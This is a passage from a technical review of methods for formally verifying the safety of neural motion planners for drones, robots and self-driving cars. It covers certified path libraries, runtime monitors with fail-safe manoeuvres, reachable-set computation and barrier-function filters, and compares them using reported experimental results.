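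The network must also be small. In the worst case, NCubeV's running time doubles with each additional neuron, and the first highway network, which has 512 neurons, is already large for this kind of proof. The theory behind VerSAILLE covers many types of network, but NCubeV accepts only ReLU networks, so it cannot verify a transformer such as DrivoR, whatever its size.

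## Planners too large to verify: proving the tracking safe instead

The largest network that Prebet and colleagues tried to verify had 512 neurons, and no network in the 2026 closed-loop competition has more than a thousand. DrivoR has 40 million parameters. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) put the limit for hard closed-loop guarantees at a few hundred neurons, while the planners they want to use often have millions of parameters. In their example, a planner with three layers of 256 neurons, the simulated paths stay within bounds, but the reachable sets that a verifier computes grow without limit.

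SaGe-MP (short for "safe generative motion planning") therefore leaves the large planner unverified. A very small network steers the vehicle along the path the planner produces, and the method verifies only the resulting motion.

### What it costs to verify the planner itself

*Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative for small planners, which is to verify their paths directly. A generative planner turns random numbers into a path. For a fixed start, the path depends only on those numbers, so a verifier can search for boxes of random numbers from which every path satisfies a requirement in signal temporal logic. The planner then samples only from these boxes. To find a box, a program first adjusts the random numbers to raise the path's score on the requirement until the path satisfies it. It then places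 a small box around those numbers and enlarges it for as long as the verifier can prove that every path from the box satisfies the requirement.

Giacomarra and colleagues tried this on diffusion models and on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce a path in a single pass. In one task, a GAN learned to cross a field of obstacles from examples that all avoided them. Only 11 per cent of the paths it generated avoided the obstacles and reached the goal. With the restricted random numbers, all of them did.

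A single verification took about 2 minutes for a GAN and about 120 minutes for a diffusion model, even though the diffusion models used only six refinement steps and paths of 15 to 17 positions. Enlarging one box ten times, with a verification each time, would take about 20 hours for a diffusion model. Verifying a diffusion model on a three-dimensional drone task was infeasible. The proof applies only to the fixed start and covers the planned positions, not the motion of a vehicle trying to follow them.

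### One fixed path and a controller of 16 neurons

SaGe-MP makes no assumptions about the planner. It needs a model of the vehicle, a limit on disturbances such as gusts, and a tracking controller. At step $k$ the controller receives the differences between the vehicle's state $x_k$ and the next $N$ points $p$ of the path:

$$e_{k,j} = p_{k+j} - x_k \qquad \text{for } j = 1 \text{ to } N$$

The tracking controller has to correct errors and prepare for the next bend, but it doesn't have to find a way around obstacles. Two layers of eight neurons were enough for most of the experiments. Nath and colleagues train the controller by simulating short stretches of motion and penalising deviations from the path and commands beyond the vehicle's limits. One controller serves all paths for a given vehicle model.

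The method then certifies paths in advance:

1. The large planner produces a path. A program discards it if it touches an obstacle or misses the goal.
2. The program treats the path as a list of fixed numbers. The vehicle's motion now depends only on where it starts and on the disturbances, and the large planner plays no further part in the calculation.
3. A verifier computes a box for every time step. The box contains every state the vehicle can be in at that step, for all starts in a chosen set and all disturbances up to the limit.
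4. The program stores the path if every box is clear of the obstacles and the last box lies inside the goal.

For the third step, the verifier treats all 100 steps as one long computation instead of going from one box to the next. It uses linear bounds to relate each later state directly to the start and the disturbances. This takes more computing but avoids the wrapping effect.

A controller that corrects errors also keeps the true sets small. Suppose a robot starts within 0.15 metres of its path, disturbances push it by up to 0.05 metres per step, and the controller removes half of the error in each step. After one step the error is at most 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.125 metres, and this bound falls towards 0.1 metres over later steps. The error never exceeds 0.15 metres, so the robot is safe on any path with more clearance than that. Without corrections, the bound would grow to 5.15 metres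 after 100 steps.

The calculation also covers paths that no vehicle could follow exactly. If a planned corner is too sharp, the boxes show where the vehicle would actually go, and the program rejects the path only if that motion is unsafe or misses the goal.

### Choosing from the library

With only one certified path, the vehicle would do the same thing every time. A diffusion planner may pass an obstacle on either side, depending on the random numbers it starts from, and Nath and colleagues want to preserve this variety. They store several certified paths in a library. At run time the planner produces a fresh path $\tau$, and the program selects the stored path $\tau^i$ with the smallest total squared distance from it:

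$$i^* = \arg\min_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \tau^i_k - \tau_k \rVert^2$$

The controller tracks the stored path, and the fresh one has no other use.

How many paths the library needs depends on how closely the vehicle should imitate the planner. Suppose the planner has proposed a certain path, and $p$ is the probability that another draw from the planner lands close to it. Nath and colleagues prove that the library contains a close match with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if its size $C$ satisfies

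$$C \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}$$

If one drawn path in twenty is close enough, and a 5 per cent chance of the library containing no such path is acceptable, the library needs ln(20)/0.05, or about 60 paths. If only one drawn path in a hundred is close enough, it needs about 300.

"Close" means within $\epsilon/L$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted difference between the two driven paths and $L$ is an upper bound on how much the tracking can magnify a difference between the planned paths. Reducing $\epsilon$ reduces $p$. If the planner's paths vary in three independent ways, halving $\epsilon$ divides $p$ by about eight, which raises the number of paths needed from 60 to about 480.

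The proof assumes that there are no disturbances, that the draws are independent, and that the proposed path and all paths close to it could pass certification. If the planner proposes a path straight through an obstacle, the bound does not apply, and the vehicle follows the nearest stored path, however different it is. Safety does not depend on the size of the library, even if it holds only one path.

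### How often the planners' own paths were safe

Nath and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, in a 5-by-5-metre area with a round obstacle. One planner was a diffusion model. Another used flow matching, a related technique in which a network learns a flow that turns random noise into a finished path. They also tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision-language model from Google, as the planner. It received a picture of the obstacles and a written request for waypoints.

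| Planner | Paths tested | Safe without the tracking controller | Safe with the tracking controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion (drone) | 126 | 78.5% | 94.4% |
| Flow matching (drone) | 108 | 68.5% | 81.5% |
| Vision-language model (wheeled robot) | 50 | Not reported | 16% |

Tracking helped the drone because its planners often produced noisy paths that it could not fly as planned. But 7 of the 126 diffusion paths and 20 of the 108 flow-matching paths were still unsafe. With the vision-language model, only 8 of 50 trials were safe, although the request included a rule against paths through obstacles. A controller that accurately follows a path through an obstacle will hit the obstacle.

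With certified paths, Nath and colleagues report 100 per cent safety in all three cases. This figure describes stored paths and holds for every start in the set and every permitted disturbance, so it is not directly comparable with the percentages in the table, which describe the planners' own paths. Safety improved because the robot stopped following the vision-language model's bad paths, although the model itself planned no better.

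### Simulation and a learned filter on the same kind of task

The drone experiments include a path that passes close to the obstacle. In a million random simulations of this path, the drone collided seven times. At that rate, a test of 100,000 simulations has an even chance of finding no collisions. SaGe-MP rejects the path without running any simulations, because the computed boxes overlap the obstacle. The overlap alone would not prove that a collision can happen, but the seven simulated collisions confirm it.

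For the wheeled robot, Nath and colleagues compared their method with a learned barrier filter, which overrides the controller when a trained network rates its command as unsafe. Only 46.4 per cent of 1,000 runs with the filter were safe. They attribute this to the filter's training, which enforces the safety condition only at sampled states. The comparison covers one filter on one task, so it doesn't show how well a verified barrier would perform.

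### From one minute to 36 minutes per path

Nath and colleagues ran the experiments on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card. Some experiments used the known equations of motion. In others, a second network had learned the motion from examples, and the verifier analysed both networks together.

| Vehicle | Duration of the path | Known equations | Learned motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 10 s | 101 s | 52 s |
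| Drone in a vertical plane | 5 s | 123 s | 60 s |
| Drone in three dimensions | 5 s | 36 minutes | Not tested |

Certifying a library of 60 paths one at a time would take about two hours for the simpler drone and a day and a half for the three-dimensional one. Graphics cards can process several paths at once. SaGe-MP needs a library because certifying a new path takes too long to do while the vehicle waits.

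The faster results for learned motion give a weaker guarantee because they apply only to the vehicle's motion as the network learned it. The learned version of the drone also had a smaller start set.

### A wheeled robot and a burger

In the hardware test, Gemini planned paths for a small wheeled robot from a photograph of food and drink on the floor. One task was to reach the goal without touching anything, and the other was to drive over a burger on the way and avoid everything else. The robot completed both tasks and stayed within the computed sets.

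The controller had trained only on paths from a different kind of planner, a network that outputs a direction of travel at each point. It could still follow Gemini's paths, and the guarantee covers them because the verifier computes new boxes for every path. If the controller had followed an unfamiliar path badly, the boxes would have been wider and the program might have rejected the path. Two tasks are too few to test whether the assumed limit on disturbances was right for the real robot.

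### What the certificate covers

A certificate from SaGe-MP applies to one stored path, one controller, one set of starting states and one limit on disturbances. It stays valid however bad the planner's output is, because that output only determines which stored path the vehicle follows. But the vehicle is limited to the paths in the library. A robot with a library for "drive over the burger" has no certified path over the apple until someone computes one.

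The start sets for all the vehicles have zero width in everything except position. For the simpler drone with known equations, the set extends 0.15 metres in each direction from the planned starting point but allows no variation in tilt, speed or rate of rotation. Strictly, a drone that starts with a drift of one millimetre per second is outside the certified set. An engineer could widen the set, but the analysis would then need larger boxes or more pieces.

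A single path does not work for a larger area because the boxes grow too big. Nath and colleagues therefore divide the possible starting positions into a grid, take one path from the centre of each cell, and certify each cell separately.

The boxes do not depend on the obstacles, which the program uses only when it checks for overlaps. If the obstacles are rearranged before the vehicle sets off, the program can recompute which cells are still safe in about 0.12 seconds. It needs the obstacles' exact positions, and they must then stay there. Each box belongs to a particular time, so the same check would work for an obstacle moving on an exactly known course. It would not work for pedestrians, who could walk across the whole test area in the five seconds that a drone's path lasts.

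The boxes also describe single moments, 0.05 seconds apart for the drones and 0.1 seconds apart for the wheeled robot. As with waypoints, the check needs extra clearance to cover the motion in between. A drone flying at 2 m/s needs an extra 5 centimetres. The certificate does not cover the error of the stepped motion model either.

The certificate ends after the last step, and to continue, the vehicle must be inside the start set of another stored path. Researchers worked on this problem before neural planners became common. Majumdar and Tedrake's funnel libraries, published in 2017, store paths together with the region around each one that the vehicle cannot leave, and the vehicle chains them so that each region ends inside the beginning of the next. SaGe-MP's paths can't be chained this way because each start set allows only one exact speed. FaSTrack, also from 2017, needs no library because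 it calculates one bound on the tracking error that holds for every path of a simplified planner. However, this takes a very large amount of computation for vehicles with many state variables. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, point out that such methods usually assume a fixed controller given by equations, not a neural one.

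### Computing the sets while the vehicle moves

Shen and Chou's program, DiffReach, removes much of the delay that makes a library necessary by computing reachable sets for many candidate plans in parallel on a graphics card. In a ten-step test with a learned motion model, it was about 100 times faster than a standard linear-bound method, and its sets were only slightly larger. For a group of six connected drones with 72 state variables, it computed 100 steps in 0.2 seconds.

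Reachable sets can be computed fast enough to use in planning. At every update, the planner considers many action sequences, computes the reachable set for each, and picks a sequence that makes good progress and keeps the set away from obstacles. In a hardware test, a robot arm pushed a T-shaped block around a forbidden area, replanning about ten times a second. Because the sets start from the current situation, no one has to anticipate that situation beforehand.

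The guarantee is weaker than SaGe-MP's in one respect. A plan whose reachable set touches an obstacle only receives a penalty, so the planner can still choose it if every alternative scores worse. A program that also rejected such plans would need a fallback for when no plans remained. Shen and Chou also state that the guarantee applies only to the learned motion model.

Long plans are still difficult. For a drone under a neural controller, the computed sets had 1.9 times the volume of the sets found by dense sampling. When the plan was five times as long, the ratio was 18.6, excluding the 42 per cent of runs in which the computed set became infinitely large. Splitting the sets by the drone's orientation reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of runs with infinite sets to 24 per cent.

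Another approach is to design the planner so that only a small network needs verifying. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) does this for robots that act on camera images. A large network condenses each image into a short list of numbers, and a small flow-matching network turns the list into actions. The verifier starts from sets of these lists, so it only has to analyse the small network, and the training keeps the resulting sets of actions tight.

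### Correcting the path instead of replacing it

Several competing methods published in 2026 keep the planner's own path and change it where necessary. Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, agree with Nath and colleagues that a guarantee should cover a vehicle's actual motion, since waypoints may be impossible to follow. But they object to replacing an unsafe plan with a prepared manoeuvre, because emergency braking can itself be dangerous in dense traffic. Their objection concerns fallback manoeuvres, but it could apply equally to a stored path chosen without regard to the surrounding cars.

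Ku and Lyu's method adjusts the car's speed along the path at every refinement step of a diffusion planner, leaving the path's shape almost unchanged. On nuPlan scenes in which the unmodified planner always collided, it reduced the collision rate to 10.29 per cent. This is a large improvement in realistic traffic, but far from a guarantee against collisions. SaGe-MP achieved its 100 per cent in a much simpler setting, where only the vehicle moves.

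Others combine a learned generator with an established planning or control method. *Robot Path Planning via Flow Matching with Safety and Adaptivity* (Holzmann, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2026) divides the work as SaGe-MP does, but without a library. Flow matching proposes a path, and a predictive controller, which repeatedly optimises the next stretch of motion, follows the path and adapts it on the way. In *Train-Once Plan-Anywhere Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Diffusion Trees* (Hassidof, 2025), a classical search planner builds a tree of possible motions, and a diffusion model suggests which actions to try. The search guarantees safety, and the suggestions make it about four times faster than classical search planners. The diffusion model was trained in a single environment, but the combined planner also worked in unfamiliar ones.

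*Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (Panagou and Fainekos, 2026) instead enforces safety and the vehicle's limits on every candidate path during refinement. Correcting every point at every stage takes a lot of computation. For a path of $H$ steps and a generator with $K$ refinement steps, a filter that does this has to solve $H \times K$ small optimisation problems. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (Jang, Ancha and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number to $H$. Its planner generates the path one step at a time as the robot moves, so the filter needs to correct only the command the robot is about to carry out.

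The guarantee of Jang and colleagues holds only if the filter can find a safe command at every step, and they do not prove that it always can. A robot that checks only its next command could reach a state in which no safe command is left. SaGe-MP avoids this problem by certifying the whole path before the vehicle sets off.

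## Checking each path while driving

A car in traffic can't rely on a library of certified paths like SaGe-MP's, because the other road users keep moving. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue that every traffic situation is different and that even groups of similar situations would be too many to verify in advance, so they check each planned path during the drive. The planner produces a path, a runtime monitor compares it with everywhere an obstacle could be, and the car performs a fallback manoeuvre if the path fails. The monitor analyses only the path, so the planner can be as large as DrivoR.

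The fallback has to be safe when the car needs it, so the monitor must reject a path while the car still has a safe alternative.

### Always keeping a safe path in reserve

Every path that the monitor accepts consists of a short stretch of the planner's path followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop. The monitor checks the two parts together. While the car drives the first part, the planner proposes a new path, and the monitor checks it with a new fail-safe manoeuvre attached. The car switches to the new path if it passes and otherwise stays on the old one, which ends in a manoeuvre that the monitor has already checked.

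Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s towards a wall 60 metres away, and a faulty planner keeps proposing to hold that speed. The monitor checks one second of driving followed by braking at 4 m/s², which together take 10 + 12.5 = 22.5 metres. It accepts the proposal at 60, 50, 40 and 30 metres from the wall. At 20 metres it rejects the proposal, so the car follows the braking part of the last accepted path and stops 7.5 metres from the wall.

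Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, prove by induction that a car that switches only to accepted paths always has a safe path. The car starts at a standstill and can remain there. At each later decision, it either switches to a new accepted path or continues on its current one, so it is always on an accepted path. The proof does not depend on how good the planner is.

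Pek and Althoff look for the last point along the planner's path from which the car can still escape, and start the fail-safe manoeuvre there instead of after a fixed time. In the example, this point is 12.5 metres from the wall. The manoeuvre can also end without stopping the car, because a car that follows another at a sufficient distance can continue safely.

A car can sometimes avoid a collision by swerving when it is too late to brake. Under the limits Pek and Althoff set for their test car, the car needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but moving into a free lane at that speed takes about 1.2 seconds, or 17 metres.

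*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each component that can take control of the car, for example to change lanes, to supply its own fail-safe path along with its planned path. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same kind of check to driving decisions from a large language model.

### Late checks, rear-end collisions and hidden objects

A slow check does not endanger the car as long as the car rejects any new path whose check has not finished. If the car starts on the path before then, the guarantee no longer holds. Checks take longer on busy streets because more road users require more computation. Gruber and Althoff therefore compute a rough, cautious answer first and refine it if time allows, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*.

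*Reachability-based Trajectory Design via Exact Formulation of Implicit Neural Signed Distance Functions* (Michaux, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a car as "not-at-fault" if it never touches an obstacle while it is moving. This is close to Fraichard's passive motion safety. A car that stops in the middle of a motorway satisfies the paper's definition, even if another vehicle then hits it. Michaux and colleagues acknowledge that stopping can be unsafe and mention two stricter definitions. One requires the car to leave everyone around it enough time to stop, and the other requires it to end in a state where it can stay safe.

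The monitor also has to know about every object that could reach the path. If the car spends $t_{\text{plan}}$ seconds planning a path that lasts $t_f$ seconds, Michaux and colleagues require its sensors to detect everything within

$$\delta > (t_f+t_{\text{plan}})(v_e+v_o)+\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{l^2+w^2}$$

where $v_e$ and $v_o$ are the highest speeds of the car and the obstacles, and $l$ and $w$ are the car's length and width. For a 5-second path, half a second of planning and top speeds of 25 m/s, a car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide has to see about 278 metres. A parked lorry can block that view. The monitor can treat the edge of the hidden area as an obstacle moving at top speed, but this makes it reject more paths.

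The monitor can also contain programming errors. Rizaldi's checker has been proved correct, including its code, but according to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), simpler monitors are standard in practice. One example continuously compares distances and speeds with thresholds, and brakes or overrides the path when a distance or speed crosses its threshold.

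### Everywhere the others could lawfully go

Planners usually avoid the most likely movements of other road users. For the fail-safe manoeuvre, Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich instead predicts the set of all positions each road user can reach without exceeding physical limits, such as a maximum acceleration, or breaking traffic rules, such as which lanes a vehicle may use. The manoeuvre must avoid all of these sets.

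The set of positions another car could reach grows quickly with time. Suppose an oncoming car is driving at 10 m/s and can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s², up to a maximum speed of 13.9 m/s. After 2 seconds it has travelled between 10 and 26 metres, so its possible positions span 16 metres. After 4 seconds they span 44 metres. A monitor that required the planner's entire path to avoid these sets would reject many reasonable paths. Pek and Althoff reduce this problem by checking only the stretch the planner's car is about to drive and the fail-safe manoeuvre after it.

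The prediction normally leaves out unlawful behaviour, though it can allow for individual road users who break a rule. The general guarantee is that if a collision happens, someone else has violated the traffic rules. The prediction also assumes that vehicles behind the car keep their distance, so a fail-safe stop doesn't have to allow for a tailgater.

Pek and Althoff say that RSS cannot give strong guarantees because it assumes that others follow common-sense rules. Their own guarantee has a similar weakness, since it assumes that others obey the law, but their prediction explicitly describes all permitted movements, with parameters that an authority could certify. They also object that RSS has no formal specification, though the later proof of its lengthwise rule in KeYmaera X partly resolves this.

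### A BMW with a malicious planner

Pek and Althoff tested their monitor in 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they replaced the planner with a program that set random target speeds and steered from side to side. They put a foam car in the BMW's lane, and the BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s without reacting to it. The fail-safe manoeuvre then stopped the BMW directly in front of the foam car.

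In another experiment, a car that existed only in the BMW's software cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the hard shoulder. In a third, it swerved around a foam pedestrian whose movement the researchers had simulated. The checks in these three experiments took 13 to 26 milliseconds. The BMW remained safe in all 127 experiments, but because the moving road users were simulated, the experiments provide little evidence of how well its sensors would detect real ones.

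The test with the malicious planner is the most relevant one for neural planners, because it shows that the car doesn't need a sensible planner to stay safe. Pek and Althoff plan the fail-safe manoeuvre using conventional optimisation with a simple linear model of the car, rather than a neural network, because the fail-safe planner has to produce a result on time and be open to inspection.

### REDEFINED: computing most of the sets in advance

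Reachable sets take more computation when the vehicle model is more detailed. REDEFINED, the method of Michaux and colleagues, does most of this computation before the drive. It uses CORA to compute where the car can be during whole families of manoeuvres, such as lane changes, each followed by braking to a stop. A few parameters specify each manoeuvre within a family. Changing them shifts the sets by a linear formula, so the car can search for a good manoeuvre without recomputing its motion.

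During the drive, a neural network calculates the distance between these sets and the sets predicted for other vehicles. This network has no training. Its fixed weights reproduce a geometric formula, in which the main task is to find the smallest of many distances. ReLU neurons can do this exactly, because

$$\min(x,y)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(x+y-|x-y|\big), \qquad |z|=\text{ReLU}(z)+\text{ReLU}(-z)$$

Michaux and colleagues use a network because a graphics card can evaluate it for many manoeuvres at once, and because it shows how to change a manoeuvre to increase the distance. The network adds no error apart from rounding, so the guarantee still holds.

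They compared six planners on 1,000 simulated drives along a kilometre of three-lane motorway, with up to 15 moving and 3 stationary vehicles. These are four of them:

| Planner | Reached the end | Stopped safely | Crashed | Average planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDEFINED | 82% | 18% | 0% | 0.29 s |
| REFINE, its predecessor | 82% | 18% | 0% | 0.50 s |
| SOS-RTD, with looser sets | 64% | 36% | 0% | 0.05 s |
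| Predictive controller without reachable sets or a fallback | 68% | 3% | 29% | 40.9 s |

The planners with reachable sets and a fallback never crashed. SOS-RTD planned fastest but stopped twice as often as REDEFINED, because its looser sets made free road look blocked. The slowest REDEFINED plan took 1.46 seconds, so Michaux and colleagues also tested strict time limits in traffic with 30 moving vehicles. REDEFINED reached the end in 84.8 per cent of drives when limited to 0.35 seconds per plan and in 76 per cent when limited to 0.25 seconds, without crashing under either limit.

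These results assume that the program is given in advance an area that contains each vehicle's future positions, so they test the planning but not the prediction of those positions.

### A network that estimates the sets

In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to estimate reachable sets. They used the verifier NNV to compute a million training examples, each pairing a car's possible states and commands with its possible states one step later. The network takes about 0.1 seconds per step, whereas NNV takes about 10.

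The network and NNV gave the same result on whether the situation was safe in all 100 random tests with one car and all 100 with two. In the one-car tests, the network's set covered 98.6 per cent of the positions in NNV's set after one step and 95.1 per cent after five.

The missing 5 per cent invalidates the guarantee. If a set is 10 metres long and the network leaves out half a metre at the front, the monitor can accept a path that ends in a collision within that half metre. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can occasionally be wrong. Even with agreement in all 200 tests, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

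An approximate network could keep the guarantee if someone proved a limit on its error and the monitor enlarged every set by that amount. The training does not provide such a limit, since it does not penalise a set that is too small more heavily than one that is too large. Proving a limit would be difficult because the network is a transformer. It would be safer to have the network pick promising paths quickly and a sound method check the chosen one.

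The method also has a problem that greater accuracy would not fix. In a lane-change demonstration, the check covers one second of motion, and the car brakes at 3 m/s² if the check fails. Braking at that rate from 8 m/s, the highest speed in the tests, takes 2.7 seconds and 10.7 metres. The induction does not apply because the accepted path doesn't include the stop.

### Correcting a command instead of rejecting it

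A monitor that only accepts or rejects has to discard a path even when a small correction would make it safe. A filter makes that correction. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function $h$ of the vehicle's state that is zero or positive when the state counts as safe. The filter permits only commands for which

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The value of $h$ may fall, but it has to fall more slowly the closer it is to zero, so it never becomes negative. In other words, $h \ge 0$ is an invariant.

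Suppose a robot can change its speed instantly and must stay at least half a metre from a wall. If $d$ is its distance from the wall in metres, then $h = d - 0.5$. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed $v$, so the condition becomes $v \le \alpha(d-0.5)$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, a robot 2.5 metres from the wall may approach at up to 2 m/s. The filter would reduce a planner command of 3 m/s to 2 m/s and leave a command of 1 m/s unchanged. In general, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the planner's.

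A car is harder to filter because its command is an acceleration $a$, which affects the distance only by changing the speed. If $h$ is the distance $d$, its rate of change is $-v$, which does not contain $a$. One solution is to apply the condition twice. The first application requires $v \le \alpha d$. The second limits how fast the margin $\alpha d - v$ can shrink, which gives $a \le d - 2v$ when both constants are 1.

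The other solution is to include the speed in $h$ from the start, for example by subtracting the stopping distance:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right)$$

Suppose the car is driving at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, it can brake at up to $b = 8$ m/s², and $\alpha$ is again 1. The table shows the highest acceleration that each filter allows. Negative values mean braking.

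| Distance to the obstacle | $h$ is the distance | $h$ is the distance minus the stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| 15 m | −5 m/s² | −1 m/s² |
| 10 m | −10 m/s² | −5 m/s² |
| 6.25 m | Outside the permitted states | −8 m/s² |

At 10 metres, the first filter requires harder braking than the car can deliver, so it has no permitted command to return, even though the car could stop in 6.25 metres. The second filter never requires braking harder than 8 m/s² as long as $h$ isn't negative. A barrier function therefore gives a guarantee only if someone has shown that a permitted command always exists, as with a control envelope.

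Jang and colleagues filter only the command that the robot is about to carry out, and they use both solutions. They apply the condition twice for a robot in a maze and include the speed for a one-legged robot that has to hop under a ceiling. In their largest maze, the filter occasionally found no permitted command, and the robot entered the forbidden area in a few runs.

### Barrier functions inside diffusion planners

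*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the barrier condition while a diffusion planner is still generating the path. At each refinement step, the planner proposes a small move for every waypoint, and the filter finds the closest moves for which each waypoint satisfies the condition. Here $\dot h$ measures the change in $h$ from one refinement step to the next. A path begins as random noise, so many waypoints start inside obstacles, where $h$ is negative. There the condition forces $h$ to rise, which pushes the waypoints out.

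In a maze task, this almost completely removed violations from the planned paths. Xiao and colleagues suggest that numerical error may explain the tiny ones that remained. But each refinement step took 0.106 seconds instead of 0.007, so a path with 256 steps would take about 27 seconds instead of less than 2.

The filter can also leave waypoints stuck at the edge of an obstacle, which Xiao and colleagues call a local trap. If neighbouring waypoints end up on opposite sides of an obstacle, the path jumps across it even though every waypoint is outside it. Two variants of the method reduce this problem by relaxing the condition at first and tightening it towards the end.

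A more basic problem is that refinement can move a waypoint anywhere, even where the robot cannot follow, because the barrier condition applies to the waypoints and does not include the robot's equations of motion. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this gap between planning and control. *Safe Flow Matching* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies barrier functions to flow matching without retraining the planner, and its guarantee also concerns the planned path.

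Jang and colleagues measured how often robots entered a forbidden area while following filtered plans. They ran 100 simulations per planner on each task, including those with the hopping robot and a wheeled robot in a warehouse. *SafeFlowMatcher* (2025) is an earlier method by three of the same researchers.

| Planner | Hopping robot: runs with a violation | Time per action | Warehouse: runs with a violation | Time per path |
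|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiffuser | 85% | 1,012 ms | 19% | 7.8 s |
| Flow matching with a filter at every refinement step | 60% | 818 ms | 19% | 8.7 s |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 99% | 830 ms | 11% | 4.1 s |
| Filter on the executed command only | 0% | 7.3 ms | 1% | 2.6 s |

All of these planners produced plans that satisfied the barrier condition, but with the first three planners, most of the hopping robot's runs still violated it. The robots did not move exactly as planned, and a filter on the plan cannot correct for this. A filter on the executed command uses the robot's actual position.

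Filtering the command can also fail. When Jang and colleagues used their filter to generate a whole lap in advance on one simulated race track, every plan satisfied the condition, but 20 per cent of the runs violated it. In the warehouse, RRT*, a classical search planner with a known map, reached the goal more often than their method (56 against 51 per cent) and had no violations. The generative planner's advantage is that it learns from demonstrations and needs no hand-written cost function.

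In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) use a predictive controller to correct the path at every refinement step during planning, aiming for a path that accounts for how the robot moves as well as for obstacles. They report better safety and success rates than earlier methods in simulations of a robot arm, and also tested the method on a real arm.

### What companies say about their safety layers

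Carmakers and their suppliers publish less about their monitors than researchers do about theirs. A monitor can apply the distances and braking responses of Mobileye's RSS to paths from any planner, but the RSS paper does not show how often monitors in production cars intervene or which braking rates they assume.

NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safety* (2025) describes Halos, the company's safety system for automated vehicles, as a combination of hardware, software, tools and models. Halos covers the computers that train the networks, the simulation and the computer in the car, so it is much broader than a path monitor. A buyer who wanted the kind of guarantee that Pek and Althoff prove would need to know whether the car checks every path and what the check assumes about other road users.

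### The cost in unnecessary braking

Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human on a 17-kilometre route into Munich to find out how often their monitor would intervene in ordinary traffic. They ran the monitor on the recordings, treating the driver's inputs as the planned path. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64 per cent) failed. They examined each failure by hand.

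| Cause | Number of checks |
|---|---|
| *Justified* | |
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 |
| The sensors' picture of the surroundings was too uncertain | 18 |
| A pedestrian suddenly stepped onto the road | 3 |
| *Unjustified* | |
| The prediction did not include a right-of-way rule | 33 |
| The program failed to find an existing fail-safe path | 14 |
| A vehicle turned into a car park that was not on the map | 7 |

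The 54 unjustified failures amount to about 12 seconds of a drive of around 23 minutes. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 per cent. Passengers might not notice that as an emergency, but a driver close behind would have to react. Engineers can fix the causes of most of these failures, such as the missing right-of-way rules. The failures caused by following too closely could persist with a neural planner, because a network that learns from human drivers may learn to follow as closely as they do.

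Gentler fail-safe braking doesn't necessarily make the ride smoother. From 50 km/h, a car takes 3.5 seconds to stop at 4 m/s² and 7 seconds at 2 m/s². A pedestrian moving at 2 m/s can cover 7 metres in the shorter time and 14 in the longer, so the monitor has to keep a larger area free and rejects more paths. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

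REDEFINED's safe stops are a more serious drawback. It ended 18 per cent of its one-kilometre motorway drives with a stop, or at least one every 5.6 kilometres on average. Its definition of safety counts a car stopped in a motorway lane as a success, and the simulation does not measure what happens behind that car.

A monitor can avoid some of this braking if it has other paths to choose from. The shield in the highway study by Prebet and colleagues could similarly choose the network's next-best action. DrivoR already generates 64 candidate paths each time it plans, so a monitor could test the next-best ones before braking.

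## Training planners to keep their distance

A runtime monitor intervenes less often if the planner rarely proposes an unsafe path, but imitating human drivers is not enough to achieve this. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a car's current speed usually predicts its speed over the next few seconds. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), a network that learns this shortcut tends to hold its speed whatever its cameras show, so it reacts too late when the vehicle in front slows. KE:SAI therefore withholds the car's speed from the network until it has learned to interpret camera images.

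Other researchers change the goal of training. Some add penalties for risky paths, but these penalties do not guarantee safety. Others restrict training so that it can only produce a safe network.

### A penalty for misjudging risk

DRiF, a planner for cars, learns to predict how risky each point around the car is. Nobody can measure the correct value, so Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, train the network on comparisons. A program takes two points from a simulated scene and decides by fixed rules which is riskier. Points where the car and another road user would be at the same moment rank highest. Next come points that both would pass at different moments, and then points that another road user will occupy. If the network gives the riskier point a value of $r_i$ and the other a value of $r_j$, the penalty is

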